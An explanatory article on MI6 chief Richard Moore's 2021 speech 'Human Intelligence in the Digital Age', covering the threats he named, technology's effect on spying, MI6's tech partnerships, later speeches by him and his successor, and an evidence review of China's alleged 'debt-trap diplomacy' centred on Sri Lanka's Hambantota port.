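# Richard Moore's 2021 speech "Human Intelligence in the Digital Age"

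## What was the speech, and why did the head of MI6 give it in public?

"Human Intelligence in the Digital Age" is a speech that Richard Moore, then head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, gave in London on 30 November 2021. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a think tank that studies defence and security, hosted the speech. Moore named China, Russia, Iran and international terrorism as the main concerns of British intelligence, argued that digital technology had made spying harder, and asked technology companies for help. Earlier that day he had warned of China's "debt traps and data traps" in a live BBC radio interview, and press reports often combined the two appearances.

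### MI6 and its chief

MI6, formally the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS), collects human intelligence, which is information obtained from people rather than from intercepted messages or satellite images. According to MI6's *What we do*, the government sets the task, and the service recruits people who have access to the information, checks what they supply and passes it to government in written reports. The Intelligence Services Act of 1994 limits this work to national security, the country's economic well-being and serious crime. MI6 has two sister agencies, MI5, which handles security at home, and GCHQ, which intercepts communications.

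An MI6 officer is an employee of the service, while an agent is an outsider who secretly gives an officer information. MI5's *How Spies Operate* explains that in the United States an FBI "agent" is a member of staff and the outsider is an "informant". An MI6 agent who is discovered may lose their livelihood or their life, which is the main reason MI6 gives for keeping its people and methods secret.

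The chief is known as C, after the first chief, Sir Mansfield Smith-Cumming, and signs in green ink as he did. According to the government page *Chief of the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS)*, C answers to the Foreign Secretary and is the only serving member of MI6 whom the government officially names.

Moore joined MI6 in 1987. Two years later he went to Istanbul as a language student and lodged with a Turkish family, as Moore (2025) recalled in *Speech by Sir Richard Moore, Chief of SIS, 19 September 2025*, one of his last public appearances as chief. He was later posted to Vietnam, Turkey, Pakistan and Malaysia, and held two directors' jobs in London. He then moved into open diplomacy, as ambassador to Turkey from January 2014 to December 2017 and as political director of the Foreign Office from April 2018. The notice *Appointment of the new Chief of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6)*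 announced in July 2020 that he would succeed Sir Alex Younger, and he took over that October. He had therefore spent most of the six years before becoming chief in jobs that involved public speaking.

### Which "first" it was

The British government refused to confirm that MI6 existed until 1992, according to The Independent's *MI6 spy chief says China, Russia, Iran top UK threat list*, though MI6 gives the date as 1994, the year of the Intelligence Services Act. Sir John Sawers gave the first public speech by a serving chief in October 2010, telling newspaper editors that secrecy "is not a dirty word". The government's notice of the speech is titled *"Britain's secret frontline" MI6 Chief speaks in public for the first time*.

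Younger's speech at the University of St Andrews in December 2018 was only his second public speech in four years, and he warned the students that they might wait a long time for another. In *MI6 'C' speech on fourth generation espionage*, he said he was speaking because he wanted people to know what MI6 does, as opposed to the myths, and because he wanted talented young people to apply. His phrase "fourth generation espionage" placed the present after the world wars, the Cold War and the rise of international terrorism. He called the new threats "hybrid", meaning cyber attacks, misinformation and disguised military force that stop short of open war. He said MI6 was adapting by working more closely with other agencies and allies, by acting covertly to change what adversaries do as well as finding out their secrets, and by making sure that technology worked in Britain's favour.

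Younger's speech had already outlined much of Moore's. Younger announced that MI6 was, "for the first time", pursuing a different kind of partnership with technology firms and universities through the National Security Strategic Investment Fund (NSSIF), a government fund that invests in companies whose products have both security and commercial uses. Three years later Moore introduced the same partnerships with the words "what is new". They were still fairly new for a service founded before the First World War, but Moore was continuing his predecessor's policy. The speeches differ mostly in emphasis, since Younger gave the fund one sentence and Moore built the last part of his speech around the request for help.

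Moore had also spoken publicly before November 2021. In April he gave Times Radio what AFP's *UK's top spook reveals so-called green spying underway* (2021) described as the first broadcast interview by any serving MI6 chief. He disclosed that MI6 had begun to check whether large industrial countries were keeping their climate promises, and that it was openly recruiting an outsider to run its technical branch as "director-general Q", a title borrowed from the James Bond films. In May he gave an online talk that was open only to Chatham House's partners, corporate members and selected donors, according to the institute's *Director's briefing* (2021).

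The IISS address was Moore's first public speech as chief, though Sawers and Younger had both given speeches before him. The BBC interview that preceded it was his first live one, but he had already been on the radio. The intelligence historian Dan Lomas distinguished these milestones in *'More Open to Stay Secret'* (2021), a commentary published the following week by RUSI, a defence think tank; many news reports simply wrote "rare" or "first". MI6's *Speech by SIS Chief Sir Richard Moore* presents his address in Prague in July 2023 as only his second public speech as chief.

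### Moore's reasons for speaking

Moore began by admitting that it was odd for the head of a secret service to address the public. The Dispatch's *The Intelligence Community Must Work to Gain the Public's Trust* (2021) quotes his reasons from the transcript. He said that speaking out was part of how MI6 holds itself to account in a democracy and keeps public support, and he hoped it would "inspire people to want to come and join us". He added that the threats had changed in ways that called for more openness. ThePrint's *UK's MI6 to be 'more open to stay secret', says chief* reports that he wished to "judiciously change" the idea that such speeches are unusual.

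Accountability in the strict sense is the weakest of these explanations, because a chief who picks his own topics and decides what to disclose is not being scrutinised. Younger had listed the formal checks in 2018: ministers authorise operations, independent commissioners review the use of investigatory powers, and Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee oversees the agencies. Voters can still learn from a speech, in general terms, what the service sees as its purpose.

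Recruitment and outside help are more practical motives. Engineers who have never thought of working for MI6 will not apply unless told they are wanted, and companies cannot offer to solve problems they don't know about. Officers need advanced tools to keep their meetings with agents hidden, and MI6 can no longer build all of those tools itself, so it has to tell outsiders something about what it needs. This is what Moore meant when he said that MI6 must "become more open, to stay secret", the line many reports used as their headline. He also said that the workforce should be as diverse as the population it serves, and in the BBC interview he supported faster vetting for recruits with technical skills.

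Moore was willing to discuss threats, job vacancies and some technical problems in public, but not the identities of MI6's agents, which the service never reveals. "Their names will go with us to our graves," he said, in a passage that RUSI quotes.

### The events of 30 November

Journalists had parts of the speech before Moore gave it. BBC's *MI6 must adapt to new technology to survive, says spy chief* drew on extracts to describe what he "will tell his audience". Nick Robinson then interviewed him on Radio 4's *Today*, the BBC's main morning news programme. By 09:54 the radio station LBC had a story on the interview, *MI6 chief* (2021), which led on China's use of money and data to get countries and individuals "on the hook". Moore then spoke at the IISS, and at 14:14 LBC had a report of the speech as delivered, *Chinese spies are targeting the UK, warns MI6 chief* (2021).

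The BBC's *MI6 boss warns of China 'debt traps and data traps'* attributes the phrase in its title, the best known of the day, to Moore's *Today* radio interview that morning. In the speech at the IISS, he said more drily that he wanted other countries to be clear-eyed about "debt traps, data exposure and vulnerability to political coercion". Some reports of the speech also include his remark that it was "overblown" to call the fall of Kabul an intelligence failure, but the BBC places that in the interview too. He later said more about what openness would mean in practice on a podcast by The Economist.

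### From the "Big Four" to a call for partners

MI6 put a transcript and a video of the speech on its website. HSToday, an American news site on homeland security, reprinted long passages. techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, summarised the argument in the order Moore made it, in a piece also titled *Human Intelligence in the Digital Age*.

After his remarks on openness, Moore discussed what had stayed the same and what had changed. Russia, China and Iran had long been three of what he "might informally call" the big four priorities, with international terrorism as the fourth (Khanna, 2021, *China, Russia, Iran and terrorism big 4 threats, says UK spy chief*). But adversaries now felt bolder, faced fewer constraints and had more resources, he said, while the international system was failing to restrain conflict. He argued that human intelligence still mattered because,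 even in a digital age, "important decisions are made by real people", and somebody has to find out what those people intend.

Moore ranked China first of the four and called adapting to its rise the "single greatest priority" for MI6. Thomas Joscelyn noted in The Dispatch that the list closely matched the one in the 2017 US National Security Strategy, except that Moore left out North Korea.

Moore called Russia an "acute threat" and cited the 2018 Salisbury poisonings, an attempted coup in Montenegro and the SolarWinds intrusion, in which hackers got into many organisations through a software supplier. He said Russia usually kept such activity deniable, but some of it, such as the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, had become so brazen that the denials were hard to believe. He warned European countries against "unbalanced concessions" to Moscow, but he also denied any wish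 to encircle Russia and offered dialogue if it changed its behaviour. At the time, Russian troops were massing near Ukraine. *Moscow Should Be in No Doubt of the West's Support*, from the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine, highlighted the passage in which Moore backed Ukraine's borders, including Crimea, and called Ukrainians a separate, sovereign people. Moore had said on the radio that President Putin did not accept Ukraine's right to be an independent state, and that the Russians needed careful signals about the consequences of intervening. He had told Times Radio much the same in April. His warnings did not deter Russia, which launched its full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022, twelve weeks after the speech.

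Moore criticised Iran mainly for its use of armed groups in other countries. He said it had built up Hezbollah in Lebanon into "a state within a state", and had then repeated the model in Iraq, where armed gangs were murdering people who tried to uphold the law. He added that Iran had a substantial cyber capability, ran an assassination programme against opponents of the regime, and was developing nuclear technology with no conceivable civilian use.

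Moore said British intelligence had disrupted "dozens" of overseas terrorist attack plans in twenty years, a figure outsiders cannot check. He expected the threat to grow now that Western forces had left Afghanistan, where the Taliban had taken Kabul in August. He said the agencies would have to work "outside in", finding and disrupting plots from beyond Afghanistan's borders with the help of regional partners, and called this extremely difficult. Britain was talking to the Taliban to test whether they would cooperate, and MI6 was collecting secret intelligence on whether they kept their promises.

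Moore had faced harder questions about Afghanistan in the *Today* interview. He conceded that the assessment of how fast Kabul would fall was "clearly wrong", but he rejected the word "failure". He told the BBC that even if MI6 had recruited every member of the Taliban's leadership council, it would not have predicted the collapse, because the Taliban did not predict it either. This is a fair point about the limits of human intelligence, since an agent cannot report a plan that nobody has made. But the speed of the collapse also depended on how soon the Afghan government's forces would stop fighting, and the people best placed to warn of that were in Kabul and the provincial garrisons.

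After discussing the four priorities, Moore turned to what he called the "overarching technological challenge", which he treated as affecting work on all of them. He said there was no longer any such thing as an analogue intelligence operation. Chinese-made surveillance equipment is used around the world, so an officer whose target is Russia or a terrorist group may still have to get past it. Russia and Iran both mount cyber attacks, and terrorists use widely available technology to hide their planning.

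Moore said MI6 had always invented things, and Professional Security's *MI6 chief speaks* quotes his examples, from the chemistry of secret writing to wartime secure speech. But he argued that MI6 could not match the scale of the global technology industry and should stop trying. "Unlike Q in the Bond movies," he said, "we cannot do it all in-house." Through NSSIF, MI6 would now open its "mission problems" to people who would not normally work with national security.

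## How did Moore think AI, quantum computing and synthetic biology would change spying?

Moore argued that MI6 needs outside help. The people it wants to know about "have online lives", he said, so even an operation that depends on one human source has a digital side. Officers must still "operate invisibly to our adversaries". They must do so in places full of Chinese-made surveillance equipment, he said in a passage that Silicon UK's *MI6 Boss Calls For Greater Co-operation With Tech Sector* quotes at length. He concluded that MI6 needs data, tools for handling it and, "most important, the talent to turn complex data into human insight".

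The last step of the argument is less well supported than the others. Knowing how to analyse data clearly helps a service find out who has access to a secret, but it is less obvious how it keeps an officer hidden. Moore gave no example, perhaps because a good one would have helped MI6's adversaries. He also did not think data could replace agents. ThePrint quotes him as saying MI6 needed its "global network of secret human relationships" more than ever.

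Earlier in the speech, while discussing China, Moore said Beijing was exporting "technologies of control and surveillance" to other governments and that MI6 had to be able to work undetected "everywhere within the worldwide surveillance web", HSToday reports. Such exports may also make the buyer dependent on China, but Moore's concern here was with his own officers. The equipment could harm them by giving a local security service abilities that only rich states used to have, or by letting Beijing see what the buyer's cameras and networks record. Moore did not distinguish between these two risks in 2021.

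### Why a false identity is harder to keep up

The BBC gave the plainest example of the problem, in its own words rather than in a quotation from Moore. It said biometric data and facial recognition have made it far harder for officers to assume false identities in hostile countries. Biometric data are measurements of the body, such as fingerprints, iris patterns or facial proportions.

Suppose an intelligence officer visits a country in spring as an engineer called Anna Reed and returns in autumn as a charity worker called Jane Cole. At an old-fashioned border, a clerk compares her face with her passport photograph and her name with a watch list. She passes both times because each passport is internally consistent and nobody at the desk remembers her. Moore later called this the "analogue world of multiple passports".

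Now suppose the border has cameras and a database. In spring, the system converts an image of her face into a set of numbers, called a template, and files it under "Reed". In autumn, her face matches the Cole passport, but the system also compares it with every template on file and finds the one under "Reed". Even without knowing who employs her, the border service now has reason to arrest her for using two names or, worse for MI6, to let her in and follow her to her agent.

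These searches make mistakes. If a system wrongly matches one pair of faces in a million, a search through ten million files will turn up about ten false matches. They protect the officer less than they seem to, because an official can rule out most of them by age, sex or fingerprints.

She could avoid the clash by using only one false name in that country, but she would still need a past to go with it. A forty-year-old engineer with no old photographs, no former colleagues online and a phone bought last week looks odd. Her real past may also be online, such as a university photograph showing her face under her real name. The Economist's *Britain's chief spook sees China as the main intelligence threat* (2021) similarly listed smartphones, apps, airport biometrics and even home genetic-testing kits among the sources that could reveal officers' "names and histories".

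Human spying is still possible despite these changes. A year before Moore's speech, David Omand, a former head of GCHQ, told The Strand Group (2020), a seminar series at King's College London, that some traditional methods had become much harder to use in a digital world. He said they cost more, took longer and demanded more care.

Moore had become more specific by February 2026, when he spoke in public with Paul Nakasone, the founder of Vanderbilt University's Institute of National Security. According to the student newspaper, the Vanderbilt Hustler (2026), he said that China combined iris recognition, mobile phones and gait recognition, which identifies people by the way they walk. He called the resulting social control "astonishing". He said China had sold much of this technology to other authoritarian states, and described the result as a "democratization" of close surveillance. So he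 was now putting more emphasis on how the equipment helps local security services than on any access it gives Beijing.

Moore is repeating his own claim here, and MI6 has an interest in sounding hard-pressed, so the agencies' actions are better evidence. In September 2025 MI6 opened Silent Courier, a portal on the dark web, the part of the internet that people reach through anonymising software. Anyone with secrets to offer can use it to contact MI6 without first meeting an officer. The Strategist's *MI6 chief's farewell tells us how an ancient craft continues to evolve* notes that the CIA has also opened encrypted channels, on Telegram among other platforms, with instructions in Russian and Persian. A service might want a portal for other reasons, such as reaching volunteers no officer would have found, but one would also expect it to build one if first meetings had become more dangerous.

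### What he said about each technology

Moore explained AI better than quantum computing or synthetic biology. He said that huge volumes of data, growing computer power and advances in data science would together bring AI into "almost every aspect of our daily lives". In the BBC interview that morning, he also said that China's AI capabilities allowed it to "harvest data from around the world" (Harding, 2021, *UK MI6 chief Richard Moore seeks help from tech sector to counter*).

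Moore said very little about quantum computing. The Quantum Insider's *In First Public Speech, UK's Spy Chief Says Country Will Invest, Innovate* presents the speech as a plan to "counter quantum threats", but it quotes only two sentences that mention the subject. In one, Moore said that "quantum engineering and engineered biology will change entire industries". In the other, he said that adversaries were "pouring money and ambition" into AI, quantum computing and synthetic biology because mastering them would give "leverage". He did not mention codebreaking, the usual reason intelligence agencies care about quantum computers. Much internet encryption relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time, but a large enough quantum computer could solve some of them. The Cyber Post linked its report of the speech to a warning that hackers could steal encrypted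 data now and read it years later with a quantum computer.

Moore mentioned synthetic biology in the same two sentences but did not explain it. He did not say whether he had in mind weapons, medicines, materials or the economic strength that comes from leading a new industry. In the radio interview he gave a general reason that would cover all three technologies, saying that "those who command the key technologies will have an advantage" in this century's contest for power.

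Moore presented the danger of these technologies as a matter of who uses them. He called their benefits "myriad" but said, "I'm paid to look at the threat side of the ledger", and the threats he listed came from criminals, terrorists and hostile states. Neither Silicon UK's long quotations nor techUK's summary of the whole speech contains any warning that AI systems might themselves be unsafe, for example by acting in ways their makers did not intend.

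He also said that the "digital attack surface", the connected systems and data through which an adversary could do harm, was "growing exponentially". He gave no figures to show exponential growth in the strict sense of a steady percentage in each period, but as a loose way of saying "fast", the claim has held up well enough. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports a speech by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, the branch of GCHQ that defends British networks. The centre expects that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old equipment, at scale, across critical national infrastructure. However, that forecast is about attackers' skill and doesn't cover the number of exposed systems.

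### More progress in ten years than in a century?

Moore said that technology might advance further in one decade than it had in the previous hundred years, and that the upheaval could match that of the industrial revolution. He attributed this to "some assessments" without naming them.

The most likely source is a prediction that was circulating in business circles that year. McKinsey's *The top trends in tech* (2021), a newsletter item from the consulting firm, said in June that the world "may see more progress" in a decade than in the past hundred years. A longer McKinsey text, which WiredGov carried the same month, credits the prediction to Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur and futurist. In October the World Economic Forum's *Top 10 tech trends that will shape the coming decade* (2021) repeated it as McKinsey's own and changed "progress" to "technological progress", the phrase Moore used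 a few weeks later. There is no proof that he or his speechwriters took it from there. If they did, the word "assessments" was too strong, because an assessment in intelligence work is a judgement that analysts reach by weighing evidence, and this was a futurist's forecast repeated without his name.

Testing the claim requires a measure, and productivity is the obvious candidate. Suppose output per hour of work grows by 1.5% a year. After a century it is about 4.4 times higher. Multiplying it by 4.4 in ten years would take growth of about 16% a year. If the decade only has to add as much output per hour as the previous century did, about 6% a year would be enough. Both rates are far above normal productivity growth in rich economies.

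But productivity can lag decades behind an invention, so it might barely reflect a decade of great discoveries. The alternative is to specify in advance what machines, medicines and materials would have to do by the end of 2031, which Moore did not do. By 2000, futurists were already predicting that the next twenty years would match the progress of the whole twentieth century. Those years passed without settling the question because nobody had agreed on what to count. Moore's prediction, which he qualified with "may", seems likely to end the same way.

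### The remedy

Moore said MI6 would respond to these technologies by becoming "more open, to stay secret". He promised to open it up "to an unprecedented degree" to partners so that it could "innovate faster than our adversaries".

Harding reports that Moore argued Britain had to give companies security clearance faster or risk getting cutting-edge technology "18 months out of date". The BBC reported that he also wanted faster vetting of technical recruits. The Economist noted that MI6 had begun advertising in the magazine for part-time staff and consultants, and welcomed applications from foreign nationals.

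The money was to come through NSSIF, the fund that Younger had already named in 2018. Computer Weekly's *MI6 will 'open up' to tech firms to innovate faster than adversaries* gives the fullest account of the fund. The government announced it in 2017 with an initial £85 million and modelled it on In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital fund. The government runs it jointly with the British Business Bank, a state-owned development bank. NSSIF buys long-term stakes in companies and works alongside private venture investors. Companies get capital and a demanding customer, while the agencies see the technology early and have some influence over how it develops.

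The fund's list of twelve priority areas gives more detail about what the agencies need than the speech did. It includes quantum technology, biological and medical technology, and ways to locate or hide identifying information about people, move data between places without detection, and "measure and infer human behaviour at scale". The companies that had received public backing by the time of the speech sound more ordinary. Hazy makes artificial data sets that keep the statistical properties of real ones without the sensitive details, Element runs a secure messaging service for organisations, and Codility tests job applicants' skills online.

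The BBC pointed out that every partner from outside the intelligence services is another possible source of leaks, however carefully MI6 vets them. Faster vetting increases that risk unless the checks also become more efficient. Moore in effect replied that falling behind was the greater risk.

By his farewell speech in September 2025, Moore could point to more activity. NSSIF was backing British firms in quantum computing, AI and synthetic biology, the three technologies he had earlier accused adversaries of pursuing. HMGCC, the government's national security engineering centre, had opened a "co-creation" site in Milton Keynes, where outside experts work on problems with its own engineers. Moore did not name a tool that had reached MI6's officers through either route. Such a tool would probably be secret, so outsiders cannot judge whether the investments and partnerships worked.

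The culture seems to have been slow to change. RUSI's *Why British spooks are reaching out to the private sector* (2025) quotes a comment from a March 2025 Economist article that the national security community finds it "really hard" to shed its lack of transparency and its caution over clearances. Moore had complained about slow clearances more than three years earlier.

### Agents in an age of AI

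Moore discussed AI at greater length in Prague in July 2023, eight months after the release of ChatGPT drew wide attention to the subject. Some people had asked whether AI would put intelligence services like his out of business. Moore (2023), in *Speech by Sir Richard Moore, head of SIS, 19 July 2023*, answered that "the opposite is likely to be true" and gave three reasons.

Moore argued that as AI makes public information easier to search, the secrets it cannot reach become more valuable. AI also helps authoritarian states produce disinformation, which makes verified reports more valuable. Besides collecting intelligence, agents can take direction from an officer, notice questions that nobody in London had thought to ask, and sometimes influence a decision inside a government or a terrorist group.

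Somewhat at odds with the rest of his argument, Moore then conceded that digital tools might one day "predict" human behaviour better than people can, and that human intelligence would increasingly mean "those things that machines cannot do". By that definition, human intelligence covers less whenever machines improve, and he expected them to improve "with startling speed". But he believed the bond that lets one person confide in another would stay "stubbornly human".

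The concession weakens Moore's case less than it might seem to, because predicting what someone will do doesn't give access to their secrets. A system that forecasts a general's behaviour from his record still lacks the order he signed this morning, which somebody who has seen it can supply. The weak point in Moore's argument is that he compared agents with AI that trawls "open source", meaning public material, but left out AI that helps to break into private networks, where many of the secrets an agent might steal are stored. If AI gets good at this, agents will face competition for documents, though less for what people say in a room or have not yet decided.

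In his Prague speech, Moore also gave the first public details of MI6's own use of AI. Staff were using it "to augment – but not replace" their judgement about how people might act. They were combining it with bulk data (very large data sets mostly about people of no intelligence interest) to find and disrupt arms shipments to Russia. He gave no figures for how well this worked.

He went further on the dangers of AI than he had in 2021. He expected ministers to ask MI6 for intelligence on hostile states' "damaging, reckless and unethical" uses of AI, promised to win the race for its "ethical and safe use", and hoped for global coordination that would include China. He admitted that nobody could be sure where the technology would lead. But he was still talking about how people use AI. A reckless state might well deploy a system it could not control, and Moore did not describe that case.

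### Metreweli and the events of 2026

Blaise Metreweli succeeded Moore in the autumn of 2025 after four years as Q, the head of technology. MI6 had openly advertised that job to outsiders in 2021, though she was a career intelligence officer. In her first public speech as chief, *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 15 December 2025* (Metreweli, 2025), she named almost the same three technologies as Moore and gave some of the reasons he had left out. She said AI, biotechnology and quantum computing were beginning to "converge" into tools that resemble science fiction, and warned that discoveries that cure disease "can also create new weapons".

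Metreweli kept Moore's position that AI should augment human skills, not replace them, and said that partnerships with NSSIF and HMGCC would matter even more. But she asked more of MI6's own staff than Moore, who had wanted to bring in people who understood technology. She wanted every officer to understand it and to become "as fluent in Python", a programming language, as in foreign languages, because she said every digital trace could affect the safety of officers and agents.

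Metreweli's larger departure from Moore was to say that control over the technologies was passing "from states to corporations, and sometimes to individuals". Moore had said that they gave leverage to rival states.

Other parts of British intelligence were growing more anxious about the pace of change. In May 2026 Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, said at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, that Britain and its allies had a "narrowing window" to stay ahead. Fortune (2026) reports that she linked the danger partly to AI's effect on warfare.

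On 5 December 2026, the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI announced a discovery of the kind that people had expected from quantum computers. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they said each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

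For a service like MI6, weak encryption could expose messages to and from agents, including old messages that an adversary has stored. Whether it does in this case depends on which algorithms are affected. Moore was right to group AI and quantum computing as sources of leverage, but he did not say that one might achieve what was expected of the other.

How Britain learned of the weaknesses also bears on Moore's plan to seek help from the technology industry. He had said that MI6 could not match the industry's global resources, but the fund he chose to bring in its help backs mainly young British companies. The two firms that found the weaknesses are American. They told the US government first, and Britain's agency learned of the weaknesses from Washington.

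## What are China's "debt traps" and "data traps", and does the evidence support the warning?

Moore spoke of "debt traps" and "data traps" on BBC radio's *Today* programme and worded the warning more carefully in his speech. In the interview, the BBC reported, he said Beijing was using its economic policies to "sometimes, I think, get people on the hook". He said a country falls into a data trap when it gives another country access to "really critical data about your society", because it loses control of the data and this erodes its sovereignty over time. He added that Britain was alert to the danger and had taken measures against it.

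At the IISS, Moore kept "debt traps" but replaced "data traps" with "data exposure" and added political coercion. HSToday quotes him attributing these problems to "dependency" on partners without independent courts or a free press, which leaves a country with a grievance nowhere to turn. This claim is about a country's weak position in a dispute with the Chinese state or one of its banks, and it could be true even if Beijing never planned the dispute. The phrase he used on the radio is harder to defend, because a trap is normally set on purpose.

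### The rest of Moore's case on China

The traps were a small part of what Moore said about China. He accused its intelligence services of large-scale espionage against people in British government, industry and research, and of using social media to make this easier. He said they also monitored the Chinese diaspora and tried to influence it, while Beijing sought to distort public debate and political decisions across the world. He condemned the loss of freedoms in Hong Kong and the detention of an estimated one million Muslims in Xinjiang, and said China was now selling the surveillance technology it used there to other governments.

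Moore worried more that China might miscalculate over Taiwan through over-confidence than about Chinese strength. He said Beijing "believes its own propaganda about Western frailties" and underestimates American resolve. He still saw a possibility of working with China on problems such as climate change. The Dispatch quotes him as saying that the threats "coexist with these opportunities for cooperation".

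Most of these charges concern harm to Britain, Taiwan or people under Chinese rule, while Moore's warning about traps was addressed to everyone else. A finance minister in Africa or South Asia who may not care much about spies in London will care about losing a port or a health database.

### How a debt trap is supposed to work

In the alleged scheme, a Chinese bank lends a poor country money for a project that will never earn enough to pay for itself. When repayments fall due, the government runs short of dollars, and China offers relief in exchange for the project itself or a political favour. Many lenders make bad loans, so this would be a trap only if Beijing foresaw the failure and lent because of it.

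*A critical look at Chinese 'debt-trap diplomacy'* (Brautigam, 2020) traces the idea of the debt trap to a think tank in northern India in 2017. Deborah Brautigam, who studies Chinese lending at Johns Hopkins University, thinks it is a myth. In the South China Morning Post, she and Meg Rithmire of Harvard described the popular picture of the borrower as "a hapless gambler who borrows from the Mafia". The main example was Hambantota, a port on the southern coast of Sri Lanka. In 2018 Mike Pence, then US vice-president, warned that it could become a forward base for the Chinese navy.

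### Hambantota

The idea for the port predates China's involvement. *The Secret History of Hambantota*, published by the American think tank CSIS, dates the first plans to 1910 and says a Canadian firm began pursuing the project in 1999. The fullest account of what followed is Jones and Hameiri's 2020 Chatham House paper, *Debunking the Myth of ‘Debt-trap Diplomacy’*. In 2006 a Danish firm judged that a first phase would be commercially viable, and Sri Lanka sought funding. President Mahinda Rajapaksa, whose home district would get the port, later said that he would gladly have accepted the money from India but that only China offered.

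There was some Chinese pressure, but it came from China Harbour, a state-owned construction firm that wanted the contract. It lobbied the Sri Lankan government to turn a modest extension of a fishing harbour into a megaproject, and exaggerated the likely benefits. It also allegedly passed at least $7.6 million to Rajapaksa's associates to help his unsuccessful 2015 re-election campaign. If that is true, it fits Moore's remark about getting people "on the hook" better than anything that later happened to the port.

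The loans came from China Eximbank, a state bank that finances exports. *Debt Relief with Chinese Characteristics* (Acker, Brautigam and Huang, 2020) reports that the bank lent $307 million for the first phase at a fixed 6.3%, repayable over 15 years, and $757 million for the second phase in 2012 at 2%. Jones and Hameiri count six loans totalling $1.34 billion. The number of ships calling at the port fell from 335 in 2014 to 230 in 2017, and the finance ministry reportedly put the port's losses for 2011 to 2016 at $230 million.

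The port did not cause Sri Lanka's shortage of dollars, although events up to this point resemble the alleged scheme. Repayments on the port loans came to $67.5 million in 2016, or 3.3% of what the country spent on servicing foreign debt that year. International bonds and other expensive commercial borrowing were a heavier burden. Acker and colleagues put them at 39% of foreign debt by 2017, against about 10% for China. China's share was somewhat larger than that because, as the Sri Lankan newspaper Daily Mirror points out, the popular 10% figure leaves out some commercial loans to the government and loans to state-owned companies. Even so, bonds accounted for 47% of the country's foreign debt repayments in 2021.

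Sri Lanka's new government asked China Eximbank for easier terms after the 2015 election. As large bond payments approached, the prime minister appealed to President Xi Jinping to refinance the port loan or take a majority stake in the port. Xi refused to refinance but promised to help find an investor. Sri Lanka also tried Japanese and Indian firms, without success. In July 2017 it leased the port for 99 years to China Merchants Port, a state-owned company, in a deal worth $1.12 billion. Of this, $973.7 million was for shares in the company that would run the port, and the two sides were to agree later on how to spend the other $146.3 million.

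The loans stayed in place. The government moved them from the port authority's books to the Treasury's and used the Chinese money to build up its foreign reserves, fill gaps in its budget and pay other creditors. The popular story that China cancelled a debt and took a port in return is therefore wrong on both points. The minister for ports thanked China for finding an investor "to save us from the debt trap", meaning the country's debts in general.

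China may still have influenced the outcome. Xi's refusal to refinance left Sri Lanka with fewer choices, there was no international tender, and China Merchants Port, which won the lease, belonged to the same state as the lender. The company also seems to have bargained hard with a seller that needed cash. Sri Lankan officials reportedly said that it had disputed the port's value and demanded another 15,000 acres for an industrial zone. Jones and Hameiri attribute this to the company's commercial plans, since it was buying into ports in several countries at the time. They also found no sign of Chinese military activity at Hambantota up to 2020, and Sri Lanka's own navy was moving its southern command there. However, that evidence covers only the first three years of a 99-year lease.

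Later research has mostly confirmed this account. The China Project's *New Report Debunks Chinese Debt Trap Narrative in Sri Lanka* reports that two Sri Lankan researchers, Umesh Moramudali and Thilina Panduwawala, obtained the original loan documents and concluded that the seizure story was untrue. Their critic Muttukrishna Sarvananthan disputes some of their figures and calls Chinese lending to the country "quasi-predatory", but he agrees that the lease was not an asset seizure, according to the Sri Lankan news site Counterpoint.

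### Beyond one port

To look beyond a single case, Acker and colleagues on Brautigam's team searched a database of more than 1,000 Chinese loan commitments to 49 African countries since 2000 for borrowers that had got into difficulty. They found that between 2000 and 2019 Chinese lenders cancelled at least $3.4 billion of debt, nearly all of it old interest-free loans, and restructured or refinanced about $15 billion more, usually by giving borrowers longer to pay. In the 16 restructuring cases they identified, no lender had seized an asset. They also found no lender that had sued an African government or charged penalty interest.

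This is good evidence against seizures, which are hard to hide, but weaker evidence about political favours, which a government may grant quietly and explain another way. The researchers also expected they had missed some restructurings, because Chinese lenders prefer to negotiate in private.

Jones and Hameiri closely studied Sri Lanka and Malaysia, the countries most often cited as victims of debt traps. They argue that China could hardly run a worldwide debt-trap scheme, because its lending involves more than twenty poorly coordinated agencies, profit-seeking state companies, and foreign governments that ask for the projects. In Malaysia, Prime Minister Najib Razak sought inflated Chinese loans for a railway and two gas pipelines so that some of the money could rescue 1MDB, a state investment fund at the centre of a corruption scandal. Senior Chinese officials helped broker the deal. After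 Najib lost power in 2018, the new government suspended the projects and eventually got the railway at a lower price.

The Malaysian case counts against a Chinese master plan, but it also shows Chinese officials helping a foreign leader, Najib, out of serious trouble, which left him owing them a favour. Voters removed him before it became clear what China could gain from this, and the next government was not bound by the favour.

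### Debt that gives a lender leverage

In a 2022 interview with The Wire China, Brautigam said she saw no evidence that Beijing deliberately lends too much in order to gain political leverage or strategic assets. She was more concerned about whether African countries could repay their Chinese loans. About half of the twenty African countries in or near debt distress owed more to China than to any other foreign government. She named Ethiopia, Angola, Zambia and Kenya as the four that had borrowed most from China, and all four were in difficulty.

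Vines (2022) reports that Chinese lenders held 12% of Africa's $696 billion external debt in 2020 and had not caused the debt distress in most cases. However, a creditor can have a great deal of power over a debt crisis even if it did not cause it.

Zimbabwe's state steelmaker borrowed $35 million from China Eximbank in 1997, according to Acker and colleagues. The bank rescheduled the debt in 2003, 2007 and 2010, and the company never paid it. China did not take the steelworks, but whenever the government defaulted on its Chinese loans, the bank apparently stopped funding other projects already under way. To get new loans, Zimbabwe had to deal with the old ones, and in 2005 it agreed to set aside a quarter of its foreign earnings from exports to China to do so. A country with half-built power stations and few other lenders would find such pressure hard to resist.

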